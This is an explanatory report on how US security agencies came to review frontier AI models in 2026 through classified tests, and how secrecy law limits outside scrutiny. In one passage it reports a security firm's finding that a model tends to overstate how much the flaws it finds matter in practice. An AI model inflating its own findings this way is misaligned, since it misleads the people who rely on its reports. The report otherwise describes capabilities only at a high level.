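# Secrecy and closed decision-making in national security control of frontier AI

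## What is being decided about frontier AI, and who decides?

In 2026 the United States government began to influence which frontier AI models companies release, when they release them and who receives them first. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the best-known ones. The government exerted this influence largely through classified tests and private talks with the companies, which most AI researchers could not observe or join.

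### From training to release

A developer trains a frontier model by running text, code and other data through a program on many thousands of specialised chips. The program adjusts a vast set of numbers, called weights, until its output is good, and anyone who has a copy of these weights has the model.

The company's own staff then use the model for work such as writing software or running experiments, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Next, the company may give it to trusted partners, organisations that receive a model before any general release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, only to such partners. In a general release, anyone can use the model through a website or an app, but the weights stay on the company's machines, and the company can still restrict or withdraw the model. Some developers also publish the weights,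 so anyone can download and modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

"Deployment" covers all of these uses, including those inside the company, so a check just before public release may come long after staff have started relying on the model. Developers also keep changing models after testing. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reproduces results from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, which examined two versions of a model, both called Mythos Preview. The later version completed a simulated network attack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had managed before.

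### The four decisions

Officials have been most involved in decisions about whether to deploy a model and at which stage to stop. A company weighs sales and competition against the harm users might do. Officials also raise the question of whether American defenders should have the model before everyone else.

Companies must also decide how far to let AI do AI research. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their more capable successors. It comes in degrees and is under way. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's figures, models write 80 percent of the company's code, and its typical engineer produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. People still have to decide how much of the remaining work to hand over and what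 checks to keep. Companies can do all of this without releasing a model, so a rule that applies only at release would not cover it.

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train, run and research models. Serving customers, doing research and training new models all draw on the same limited supply, and a government can change how it is allocated by favouring one company or one use. Anthropic expects these choices to matter more once AI does the research. In the report that Goldstein quotes, it predicted that the pace of progress will then be "determined entirely by the availability of compute".

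Developers or governments may also choose to slow development. Anthropic thinks a slowdown would probably be good if it could work, but that an effective one would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Pausing a single line of research requires less coordination. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had asked frontier companies to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption, though it was unclear whether all of them did.

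### Why software flaws drew in the security agencies

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that can let an intruder in. Until the software's maker fixes it, anyone who knows about it can use it. Finding vulnerabilities used to take scarce experts a long time. According to Goldstein, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in April 2026 than they had in the previous 15 months combined, according to a summary by the journalist Derek Thompson, quoted by thezvi.

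A list of software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders, and whoever gets it first has the advantage. A witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in June that state-backed hackers were already using AI to study ways to break into software. Later that month, the National Security Agency (NSA) posted a joint statement by the cyber security chiefs of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They warned that AI was rapidly transforming cyber risk.

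The NSA both defends American networks and spies on foreign ones, so it had two reasons to care about frontier AI. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the agency was using versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to gauge how well the model found weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

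An agency doing that work wants early access for reasons mostly unrelated to whether a model is safe for the public. It also has reasons to keep its findings secret, because an unrepaired flaw is most useful while nobody else knows about it.

The security agencies became involved because of hacking. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the arrival of Mythos "really a cyber moment". thezvi objects that officials treat the cyber threat as unique and cannot imagine similar threats. The objection matters because expertise in hacking does not settle the problems raised by AI-run research, the division of compute or a general slowdown.

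### The agencies

Companies still formally make the decisions about frontier AI. In June 2026, President Trump created a voluntary review through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and expressly ruled out using it to create a mandatory licence. Several agencies share the work of the review.

The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Its director holds several posts, including command of US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks, according to General Joshua Rudd's written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) before he took the job. Under the order, the director also decides, after consulting other offices, which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those subject to the review because of their advanced cyber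 capabilities. VandeHei writes that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, but he names no official as his source. He also calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the top models for dangers, which seems inconsistent with the record of its civilian counterpart.

That counterpart is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to an announcement that the government took down and thezvi preserved. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI was renamed in the autumn of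 2026, and NIST's page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists official duties that include leading unclassified evaluations and helping industry write voluntary standards.

CAISI is small and weaker than it was. The Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It also found that CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Publication did not stop entirely, since NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-June, a week after the press first reported that the White House was reining in the centre.

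The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks. Trump told it to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Of all these bodies, CISA is the closest to the people who will have to fix vulnerable systems. It also helps design the classified tests.

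The Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Since October 2026 the director, Jay Clayton, has also led a new AI task force that Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force. It answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The list, as ABC News reported it, did not include academics or independent evaluators.

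The National Security Council is where the president and senior officials decide security policy across departments, and its staff coordinates the agencies. Its part in the order is smaller than that role would suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the council under the directives for civilian networks but not under the tasks on model review. Two other White House offices have had more influence, those of the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to co-manage CAISI, and that three of the agency's senior officials would now report to them.

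These bodies have fought over the work. In the spring the cyber director's office proposed a large model-testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence, and Commerce officials resisted. One person described the dispute to the Washington Post as a "knife fight", in a passage that thezvi quotes. No such centre has appeared in public, but by the end of the year the NSA director was designating models and the intelligence director was running the task force, so the security side had clearly gained more control over the work.

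### Clearances, need to know and secure rooms

Much of what these agencies do with AI models is classified, which means only people with a security clearance and a need to know may lawfully see it. A clearance is a federal agency's finding, after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see national secrets. Its three levels, confidential, secret and top secret, are based on how much damage a leak could do. Intelligence sources and methods have separate, stricter rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) states that a clearance alone does not give access to any particular document. The holder must also need the information for their job and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

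A person can apply for a security clearance only if a government agency sponsors them. They must work for the government or one of its contractors and, with rare exceptions, be a US citizen. An independent evaluator who wants to examine a classified test therefore depends on the government for access, and often on the same agency that ran the test. Members of Congress need no clearance because the Constitution alone sets the conditions for holding their office, but that reasoning does not cover their staff.

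People must usually read classified documents where they are kept. According to The IT Law Wiki, nobody may take classified information off the controlling agency's premises without permission. The most sensitive intelligence stays in sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), secure rooms that resist eavesdropping, and visitors leave their phones outside. Someone who reads a test result in a SCIF cannot take it back to the office to compare with other data, or ask an uncleared colleague whether the method is sound.

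*Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), the executive order that sets out the classification system, allows the government to classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. The order lists code-breaking and system vulnerabilities among the eligible subjects. The NSA's score for a company's model can therefore be classified, but the company's own measurements of that model do not become classified merely because they are alarming.

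### The people outside

"AI policy community" is a loose name for the independent evaluators, academics, safety researchers, civil society groups, standards experts and legislative staff who work on AI policy. Some of them know the models well. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, reminded the White House in a June letter that leading labs consistently bring in outside researchers and benchmarking groups to measure capabilities and look for weaknesses (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also praised the NSA's expertise and asked that CAISI keep publishing.

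Outsiders understand what test results mean in a way that an official reading a summary may not. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026. It estimated that the model could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. The plausible range was 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could hardly measure anything higher. At an 80 percent success rate, the figure fell below four hours. An official who saw only one of these numbers could be frightened or reassured, depending on which it was. The security firm XBOW found the model extremely strong at auditing source code but weaker at confirming that a flaw was exploitable, and prone to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice. Anyone judging the danger by a raw count of flaws would need to know this. Both sets of findings were public, and thezvi collects them.

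Government can hire such people, and has. But a team with security clearances cannot easily invite outsiders to look for its mistakes, and much of the outside community's usefulness comes from finding mistakes without being asked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a commentary on Trump's order, argues more generally that nobody should accept what AI systems produce on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Outsiders also lack information: they cannot see what foreign intelligence services are attempting or which flaws the NSA already knows about, and either could change the right decision about a release.

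Some official channels remain open to them. CAISI has a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined, and NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. Such comments can improve how the government tests models in general, but they give the commenter no say over whether a particular model is released.

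## How does a national security process differ from an ordinary policy process?

Suppose the United States wanted to require a government review before the release of any model able to complete half of a set of simulated network attacks. The figure is invented, but officials would have to choose a test, a cut-off and a time limit for the review. They could write the rule the way the government regulates aircraft parts, or the way it decides which foreign networks to spy on. Both processes might produce the same text, but the people who had a chance to change it would be very different in each.

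### The ordinary route

An agency can bind companies only if Congress has given it that power. Suppose Congress has told the Commerce Department to set conditions for releasing frontier models. The department's staff draft a rule, often after talking informally to companies and other agencies, and the White House budget office reviews the draft if it is important enough. Outsiders see little of this stage.

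The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules. According to the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* page, an agency must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, citing its legal authority and describing the proposed rule or the issues involved. It must then let interested people submit data, views and arguments.

At this point an evaluator could object that "half" means little until the department states how many attempts a model gets and how much compute it may use. METR's results for Mythos Preview looked very different at two success rates, which shows that the choice of measure can matter as much as the number. A hospital might ask for earlier access to the model, and a small developer might say it cannot afford the test.

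After considering the comments, the department publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Courts also expect the department to answer significant objections. A rule that imposes a new obligation normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, and anyone affected may later petition the department to amend or repeal it.

Other laws let outsiders examine and challenge the department's work on the rule. If the department asks a panel of outside experts where to set the cut-off, the Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires it to announce the panel's meetings, open them to the public and balance the panel's membership. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request the test results behind the cut-off, and congressional committees can question the officials in public. A company harmed by the rule can sue, and a court can strike the rule down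 if the department exceeded its powers or acted arbitrarily, for example by ignoring important evidence. Judges normally look at the record the department had when it decided, so its staff have a reason to address unfavorable evidence before the decision.

This process is slow. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites one analyst's observation that companies had recently released six models in three months, while a contested federal rule can easily take more than a year. To allow for urgency, the Act lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", but the agency must publish that finding and a brief statement of its reasons.

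### The national security route

The same rule could instead begin in the National Security Council, which traditionally works through layers of committees. Agency specialists meet first, the agencies' deputy heads take up whatever the specialists cannot settle, and cabinet members and finally the president decide the hardest questions. The National Security Agency might bring a paper on what recent models can do to military networks. Commerce might reply that the proposed cut-off would catch too many harmless models, and the disagreement would go to the deputies.

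Disagreements within the national security bureaucracy can be serious. Deeks (2023), in *Who's Tackling Classified AI?*, draws on her experience as a deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council and describes the bureaucracy as surprisingly diverse. A career diplomat and a CIA field agent will see an issue differently, as will a Pentagon cyber specialist and a Justice Department lawyer. Deeks nonetheless contrasts these officials' closed deliberations with the Commerce Department's public request for comment on AI rules in spring 2023. She proposed polling officials across the security agencies with software that finds points of agreement. This would bring in more views, but only from inside the government.

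Next, an official classifies the papers under Executive Order 13526, which Obama signed in 2009. In August 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, confirmed in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that this order still defines the rules. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with designated or delegated authority may make an original decision to classify. They must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do, and they must set a date or event for declassification, normally no more than 25 years away. The default is ten years if they cannot settle on an earlier date or event.

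A critic of the imagined rule could cite the order's limits on classification. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. If they have significant doubt about the need to classify something, they must leave it unclassified, although this requirement creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

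Most classification needs no new decision by one of these officials. Anyone who summarises a classified paper must carry its markings over to the new document, a practice called derivative classification. If the cut-off is secret, every slide and email that repeats it is secret too. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified items if the items together reveal something they do not reveal separately. This could in principle apply to a compilation of public test scores.

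Only people with a clearance and a need to know can then see the information. The NSA might tell a company that its model exceeds the limit without explaining how the agency measured that. For exceptionally sensitive matters, a few cabinet members and the intelligence director can create a special access program, which admits only a small group of the people with the right clearance. The agency head can restrict ISOO's access to ISOO's director and one other employee, and in extreme cases to the director alone.

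This process produces a decision memo, a test procedure and some messages to companies. There is no public draft or file of comments, and nobody has to publish reasons. In *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1996), a federal appeals court held that the National Security Council is not an agency under FOIA. Its records generally fall under the Presidential Records Act instead, so the public can't request them until at least five years after the president leaves office, when the models in question would be long out of date.

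FOIA generally bars the government from penalising people under a rule that it should have published but did not, unless they had actual and timely notice of it. That protects millions of taxpayers better than it protects a handful of AI companies, because officials can notify each company privately without telling the public about the rule.

### How the law switches the safeguards off

Each safeguard in the ordinary policy process has its own exception, so a single declaration of "national security" does not suspend the whole process. An agency may qualify for one exception and not another.

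Agencies must ordinarily publish a draft rule and take comments, but not to the extent that the rule involves a military or foreign affairs function. An agency can use this exemption even for a rule that contains nothing classified. The Pentagon could plausibly claim it for a rule about models that defend military networks. The Commerce Department would have a harder time claiming it for a rule about the general sale of a commercial product, even one with military uses. In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on federal procedure, proposed narrowing the exemption to matters that an executive order specifically requires to be secret. It also urged agencies to use the ordinary procedure voluntarily in the meantime. The law still contains the broader exemption.

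An agency may not need the military exemption to avoid notice and comment. *Reg Map*, the government's guide to rule-making, also lists general statements of policy and rules about contracts as exempt. A voluntary arrangement such as the 2026 framework formally binds nobody, so the government can probably skip notice and comment without citing defence.

FOIA's Exemption 1 lets agencies withhold records that officials have properly classified under an executive order in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. Judges can review whether the classification was proper, and since 1974 the law has expressly allowed them to inspect the records in private, but they give substantial weight to the agency's sworn explanation of the harm disclosure would cause. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, known as a Glomar response, if the answer would itself reveal a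 secret.

The NSA has further protection under a 1959 statute that shields information about its activities. FOIA's Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold what other statutes protect, and courts have applied the 1959 statute to unclassified records too. A test result could therefore be easier to obtain from Commerce than from the NSA, even if both had run the same test on the same model.

The advisory committee law does not cover groups made up entirely of federal officials, so the council's committees were never subject to it. It fully exempts the CIA's advisory panels, and it exempts those of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence when the director finds that national security prevents compliance. Other agencies can close the parts of a meeting that would reveal classified information. The director's exemption could matter for AI if the task force Jay Clayton leads takes advice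 from outside experts through his office.

If a company gets as far as court, the government may invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence when disclosure would pose a reasonable danger to national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern doctrine in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of civilians killed in a military aircraft crash sought the accident report. The head of the department must claim the privilege personally, and the court decides whether the claim is justified. In *Reynolds*, the justices accepted the claim without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the secret equipment on board. The privilege can end a lawsuit if the withheld evidence is central enough to the case.

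Judges also defer to the executive on security matters even when nobody invokes a privilege. *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned a man who lost his job at a Navy submarine facility because the Navy denied him the required clearance. The Supreme Court observed that courts had traditionally been reluctant to intrude on military and security decisions unless Congress had provided otherwise. An independent evaluator who could not get a clearance to see a test would therefore have little chance of persuading a judge to overrule the agency. This deference is partly a judicial habit, so its strength varies, and a clear statute can reduce it.

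### Four things that can be secret

Officials who defend secrecy in general may need it for only one part of a decision. For the imagined rule, the effect on outsiders would depend on which part officials hid.

| What is secret | Example under the imagined rule | What outsiders can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The flaws a model found in a military network | Argue about the cut-off using other evidence |
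| Criteria | The test and the score that triggers review | Ask for a standard, but not judge whether it is sensible |
| Outcomes | Which models went over the line, and what officials asked for | Criticise the standard, but not learn whether officials apply it evenly |
| Existence | The fact that any review takes place | Almost nothing, unless somebody leaks it |

Secrecy is easiest to justify for facts, since a list of unrepaired flaws would help an attacker. The case for keeping criteria secret is more mixed. Publishing the exact test tasks would let developers train their models on them, but publishing the level of ability that triggers a review would reveal much less. Similarly, an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, on the Biden administration's plans for AI in national security argued that agencies should be able to disclose "general rules and legal analyses"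 even when they cannot disclose operations. Its example was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on surveillance in secret. The government must review the court's significant opinions for release, and it has published many of them with operational details blacked out.

The law review article *Secret Law* (2018) gives as its first principle for reform that the government should keep no secrets about the scope of secret law. Trump's June order partly meets this demand. The public can learn from the text the White House published that a review exists and which office decides, but the order also requires a "classified benchmarking process".

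*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) distinguishes shallow secrets from deep ones by whether the public knows they exist. A secret is shallow when ordinary citizens understand that the government is withholding something and can make some estimate of what it is. It is deep when a small group of similarly placed officials hides its existence, so that nobody else can check or influence what they do with it. Pozen took the terms from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who had used them for private dealings such as contracts. He argues that government secrets fall along a continuum, and he measures their depth by how many people know, what sorts of people know, how much they know and when they find out.

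Who knows a secret can matter more than how many people know it. In Pozen's example, the CIA is planning to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers could change the outcome, because their main duty is to enforce the law and the law forbids the plan. By the same reasoning, telling a few civilian evaluators who had no part in writing the imagined cut-off would check it more than telling fifty more NSA analysts. Timing also matters, because evaluators who hear about the cut-off only after a model is released can criticise the decision but no longer affect it.

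How much people know is the hardest of these to judge. Published rules about secrecy make the secrets under them shallower, because people know roughly what kind of thing officials may hide, but some secrets are still unexpected. Pozen discusses the government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War. Americans knew that there was a war and that military plans were secret, but they had no reason to expect such experiments. In a milder case from frontier AI, anyone who read the June order would expect secret tests of hacking ability, but would hardly have guessed that officials were asking companies to pause a line of mathematics. Until VandeHei reported that request, it was a much deeper secret than the tests.

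Depth matters in practice because, as Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010), a post on a blog about government records, points out, people find it difficult to request information that they do not know exists. Pozen concludes that deep secrets are much harder to justify than shallow ones, but accepts that some deep secrets are harmless and some shallow ones very troubling. Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal conduct. Knowing that a file exists does not help much if no court will order its release. So although depth is a good measure of how far outsiders can respond to a secret, it is a poor measure of whether the secret is lawful or wise.

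### Closed without being classified

A policy process can exclude outsiders even when nothing in it is classified. Frazier and Rozenshtein, both law professors, describe how this happened with the June order. In May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning to object that a voluntary review could become a licensing system.

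Outsiders knew what was at stake only because someone leaked a draft. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, that draft would have let the government have a model for 90 days before release. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. The government may have had good reasons for the change, but it did not have to publish them, and nobody outside the talks could comment on the new figure. In an ordinary rule-making, the government would have had to explain a two-thirds cut in the central time limit well enough to survive a court challenge.

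Companies and officials can settle much more by private agreement than in an ordinary policy process. By contract or over the phone, they can decide which version of a model the government tests, how long the test lasts, who sees the results and whether the company delays its launch. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who called such dealings "opaque and essentially lawless". Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft order, despite its classified benchmark, because they thought a published procedure was better than access arranged through back channels on terms that change from case to case.

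The government can legally withhold information that isn't classified. FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that companies give to the government, and Exemption 5 covers much of the internal discussion before a decision. Agencies have also long put restrictive labels on unclassified documents. A House subcommittee counted 62 such labels in 1971, and the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Congress set up in the 1990s, found more than 50 in use.

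Secrecy under a nondisclosure agreement is in some respects harder to challenge than classification. An official who classifies a test result must have the authority to do so, be able to describe the damage disclosure would cause, and set a date when the classification ends. A company and an agency that sign a nondisclosure agreement don't have to do any of this, and the panel that hears classification appeals has no authority over their agreement. No company would demonstrate an unreleased model in front of its competitors, and agencies also consult industry privately before they propose ordinary rules. But ordinary rule-making later produces a public draft that outsiders can criticize.

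### Secrecy as a form of regulation

The same commission gave the most influential account of why secrecy is not subject to the checks that apply to other rules. People usually call it the Moynihan Commission after its chairman, Democratic Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York. Its members included the conservative Republican Jesse Helms, and its 1997 report was unanimous.

The commission described secrecy as a form of government regulation. Moynihan (1997), in *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan*, explained to a Senate committee that ordinary regulation concerns how citizens must behave, while secrecy concerns what they may know. Unlike with other regulation, "the public cannot know the extent or the content" of secrecy regulation.

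Moynihan pointed out that secrecy lacked the reforms that had opened ordinary regulation to the public. By the 1930s federal agencies were issuing many rules that had the force of law but were hard for the public to find. Congress responded with the Federal Register Act in 1935, so that people could read the rules, and the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946, so that they could take part in making them. By contrast, presidents built the classification system through a series of executive orders, except for nuclear information and intelligence sources and methods, which have their own statutes. Congress mostly limited itself to occasional hearings.

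Under the imagined AI rule, a classified process would regulate two groups. Officials would tell a few developers when to submit a model, and they would control what everyone else may learn about that requirement. The developers would at least know the rule exists and could complain to the officials who run it.

The comparison with regulation is imperfect, because the government can publish a rule about aircraft parts without making anyone less safe, but a detailed account of what is secret can give the secret away. The commission allowed for this by asking Congress to write the standards and procedures for classification into law, but not the contents of individual secrets. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, information would have stayed classified for only ten years unless an agency recertified that it needed protection. After 30 years, the agency would have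 had to show that disclosure would cause harm.

Moynihan called secrecy "at times terribly necessary", but he argued that officials would respect the important secrets more if there were fewer secrets overall. The commission also cited a 1970 Pentagon science task force, which warned that classifying technical information could easily do more harm than good by stifling critical discussion. Congress never passed the general statute. In September 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* described the recommendation as largely ignored and asked Congress to take it up again.

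### How much do officials overclassify?

Overclassification means classifying information that does not meet the standard for classification, or classifying it at a higher level than it needs. Almost everyone who has studied the system thinks overclassification is common, but the best-known figures are guesses. According to The Washington Times (2004), a House subcommittee chairman said at an August 2004 hearing that estimates ranged from 10 to 90 percent of current secrets.

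The most often repeated estimate, that half of all secrets are improperly classified, came from the same hearing. Carol Haave, then the Pentagon official responsible for counterintelligence and security, gave the figure, and Secrecy News (2004) put it in a headline. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later explained in *Managing Sensitive Information* that this was her own estimate. It included documents that should have been classified at a lower level, such as secret instead of top secret, so it does not show that the government could safely publish half of its secrets.

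The 90 percent end of the range is no better supported. Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of Ronald Reagan's National Security Council, estimated that only a tenth of classification was for the "legitimate protection of secrets". The National Security Archive, a private research group that collects declassified documents, repeats his figure but considers the extent of overclassification impossible to measure.

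Audits and appeals give better evidence, though about narrower sets of documents. In 2006 ISOO examined a sample of historical records that agencies had withdrawn from public access at the National Archives. It judged 24 percent of the withdrawals clearly inappropriate and another 12 percent questionable, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006). The federation treated this result as representative of the whole government, which goes further than the sample supports. The records were old, and many were originally unclassified papers that the CIA classified later, in some cases after 50 years. Results also differed by withdrawal project. The share of sampled records that clearly met the standard ranged from 50 to 98 percent, according to the National Archives' *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access*.

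The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials, makes the final decision on most disputed secrets unless the president overrules it. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) reports that the panel reviewed more than 2,400 documents between 1996 and fiscal year 2015, released more information from over 1,800 of them (about three-quarters), and declassified 694 in full. These documents are not typical of all secrets, because someone cared enough to appeal over them. But they show that when other officials review an agency's refusal, they usually find that it went too far, though they often still keep part of the document secret.

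Officials also have incentives to classify too much, and few are punished for doing so. The incentives listed by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, include a culture of secrecy, fear of punishment for failing to protect sensitive information, and the ease of classifying a document.

Nobody can reliably calculate what percentage of the whole government's secrets are unnecessarily or excessively classified, because there is no reliable count of secrets. The last figures are for 2017, when agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. ISOO then stopped reporting totals because the agencies' data were so poor. The audit and the appeals support the modest conclusion that a substantial share of classification is unnecessary or excessive, but they don't show how much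 of a classified AI evaluation would fall into that share.

Wrong classifications are also slow to correct. ISOO reported that the appeals panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed its deadline to respond. An evaluator who appealed the classification of a model's test score would join that queue, while the review before the model's release might last only 30 days.

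## What does the 2026 US review framework say, and what is secret?

Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for reviewing models that exceed a certain threshold. They finished the framework by early August 2026 but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore know only what Trump told officials to build, and many accounts misdescribe even those published instructions.

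### How the order came about

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 began the process, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The government already had a way to see models before release. In May the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, pointed out that CAISI was testing frontier models with the companies' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI had been submitting theirs since 2024, and many of the other leading labs had just joined them.

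The institute endorsed a proposal by Dean Ball and the law professor Kevin Frazier to extend this arrangement modestly. Companies would give CAISI any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before public release, and the government would use the time to identify threats and coordinate a response. The institute argued that the proposal needed no new legislation or legal authority. The proposal would also have left a civilian agency in charge.

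The White House preferred a review in which the security agencies made the main decisions. After Trump called off the May signing, the dispute inside the administration seems to have done little except shorten the review. A commentary in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a LessWrong post, calls the shorter review the only major difference from the leaked draft. Its writer had expected much larger concessions and considered the result a win for the officials most worried about safety and a loss for David Sacks and his allies. Duque (2026), in *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*, found the final order narrower than many in Washington had expected. Expectations evidently varied, so the comparison with the draft is more useful.

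Some of the order's tasks resemble those in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the emphasis has shifted from safety (for example, making models act on human values) to security against threats such as cyberattacks. The Brennan Center (2026) described the new order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with its recognition that it could not ignore serious national security risks.

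### A classified test and a secret threshold

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register, assigns the work to the Treasury, the Pentagon acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through CISA. They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI.

Their first task is to "develop and maintain" the classified benchmarking process. A benchmark is a set of tasks that lets testers compare models. For hacking, the tasks might include finding a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits it, and moving through a simulated network. Officials must then choose the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order does not specify any tasks, scores or number of attempts. Because officials must also maintain the process, they can presumably change the threshold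 later, and the order does not require them to announce the change.

The order mentions only "advanced cyber capabilities" as the basis for designation, so a model that was excellent at AI research or biology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The Center for American Progress describes covered frontier models more broadly, as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. That is a reasonable definition of a frontier model, but not the order's definition of a covered one.

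The NSA director makes the determination. This could mean setting the threshold, designating individual models or both, though the wording is usually read as both. The director must consult the cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Pentagon, as appropriate. Commerce, CAISI's parent department, is not on this list, so it has a say in designing the process but no guaranteed say when the NSA applies it, despite CAISI's testing experience.

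The word "voluntary" describes the framework but not the benchmarking. Section 3 would not stop the NSA from buying access to a model like any other customer, testing it, and designating it without the developer's agreement. The developer could still refuse early access to its next model.

Officials are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". Section 3 mentions researchers only here, and it lets officials decide who qualifies. The LessWrong commentary notes that most staff at the AI companies have no clearances, so the engineers best able to spot a mistake in the NSA's test of their model may be unable to read a classified assessment.

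### When the 30 days begin

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The word "other" makes the government the first trusted partner, ahead of the banks, software makers or utilities that might receive the model next.

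Many accounts instead count the 30 days back from the public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the order as asking companies to share previews before models "are released to the public". *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) places the period "before release". The Congressional Research Service gives the correct sequence.

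Suppose a company plans to give a model to selected partners on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October. Under the order, the government's access could begin on 2 August. Under the common misreading, it would begin on 1 September, the same day the partners received the model. The NSA could therefore have the model for up to 30 days before other defenders do. The order also does not limit the whole delay to 30 days, because it sets no length for the partner stage.

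The period has a maximum but no minimum, so a company could offer one week and still be within the order's terms. The order also leaves open whether the government must return or delete anything afterwards.

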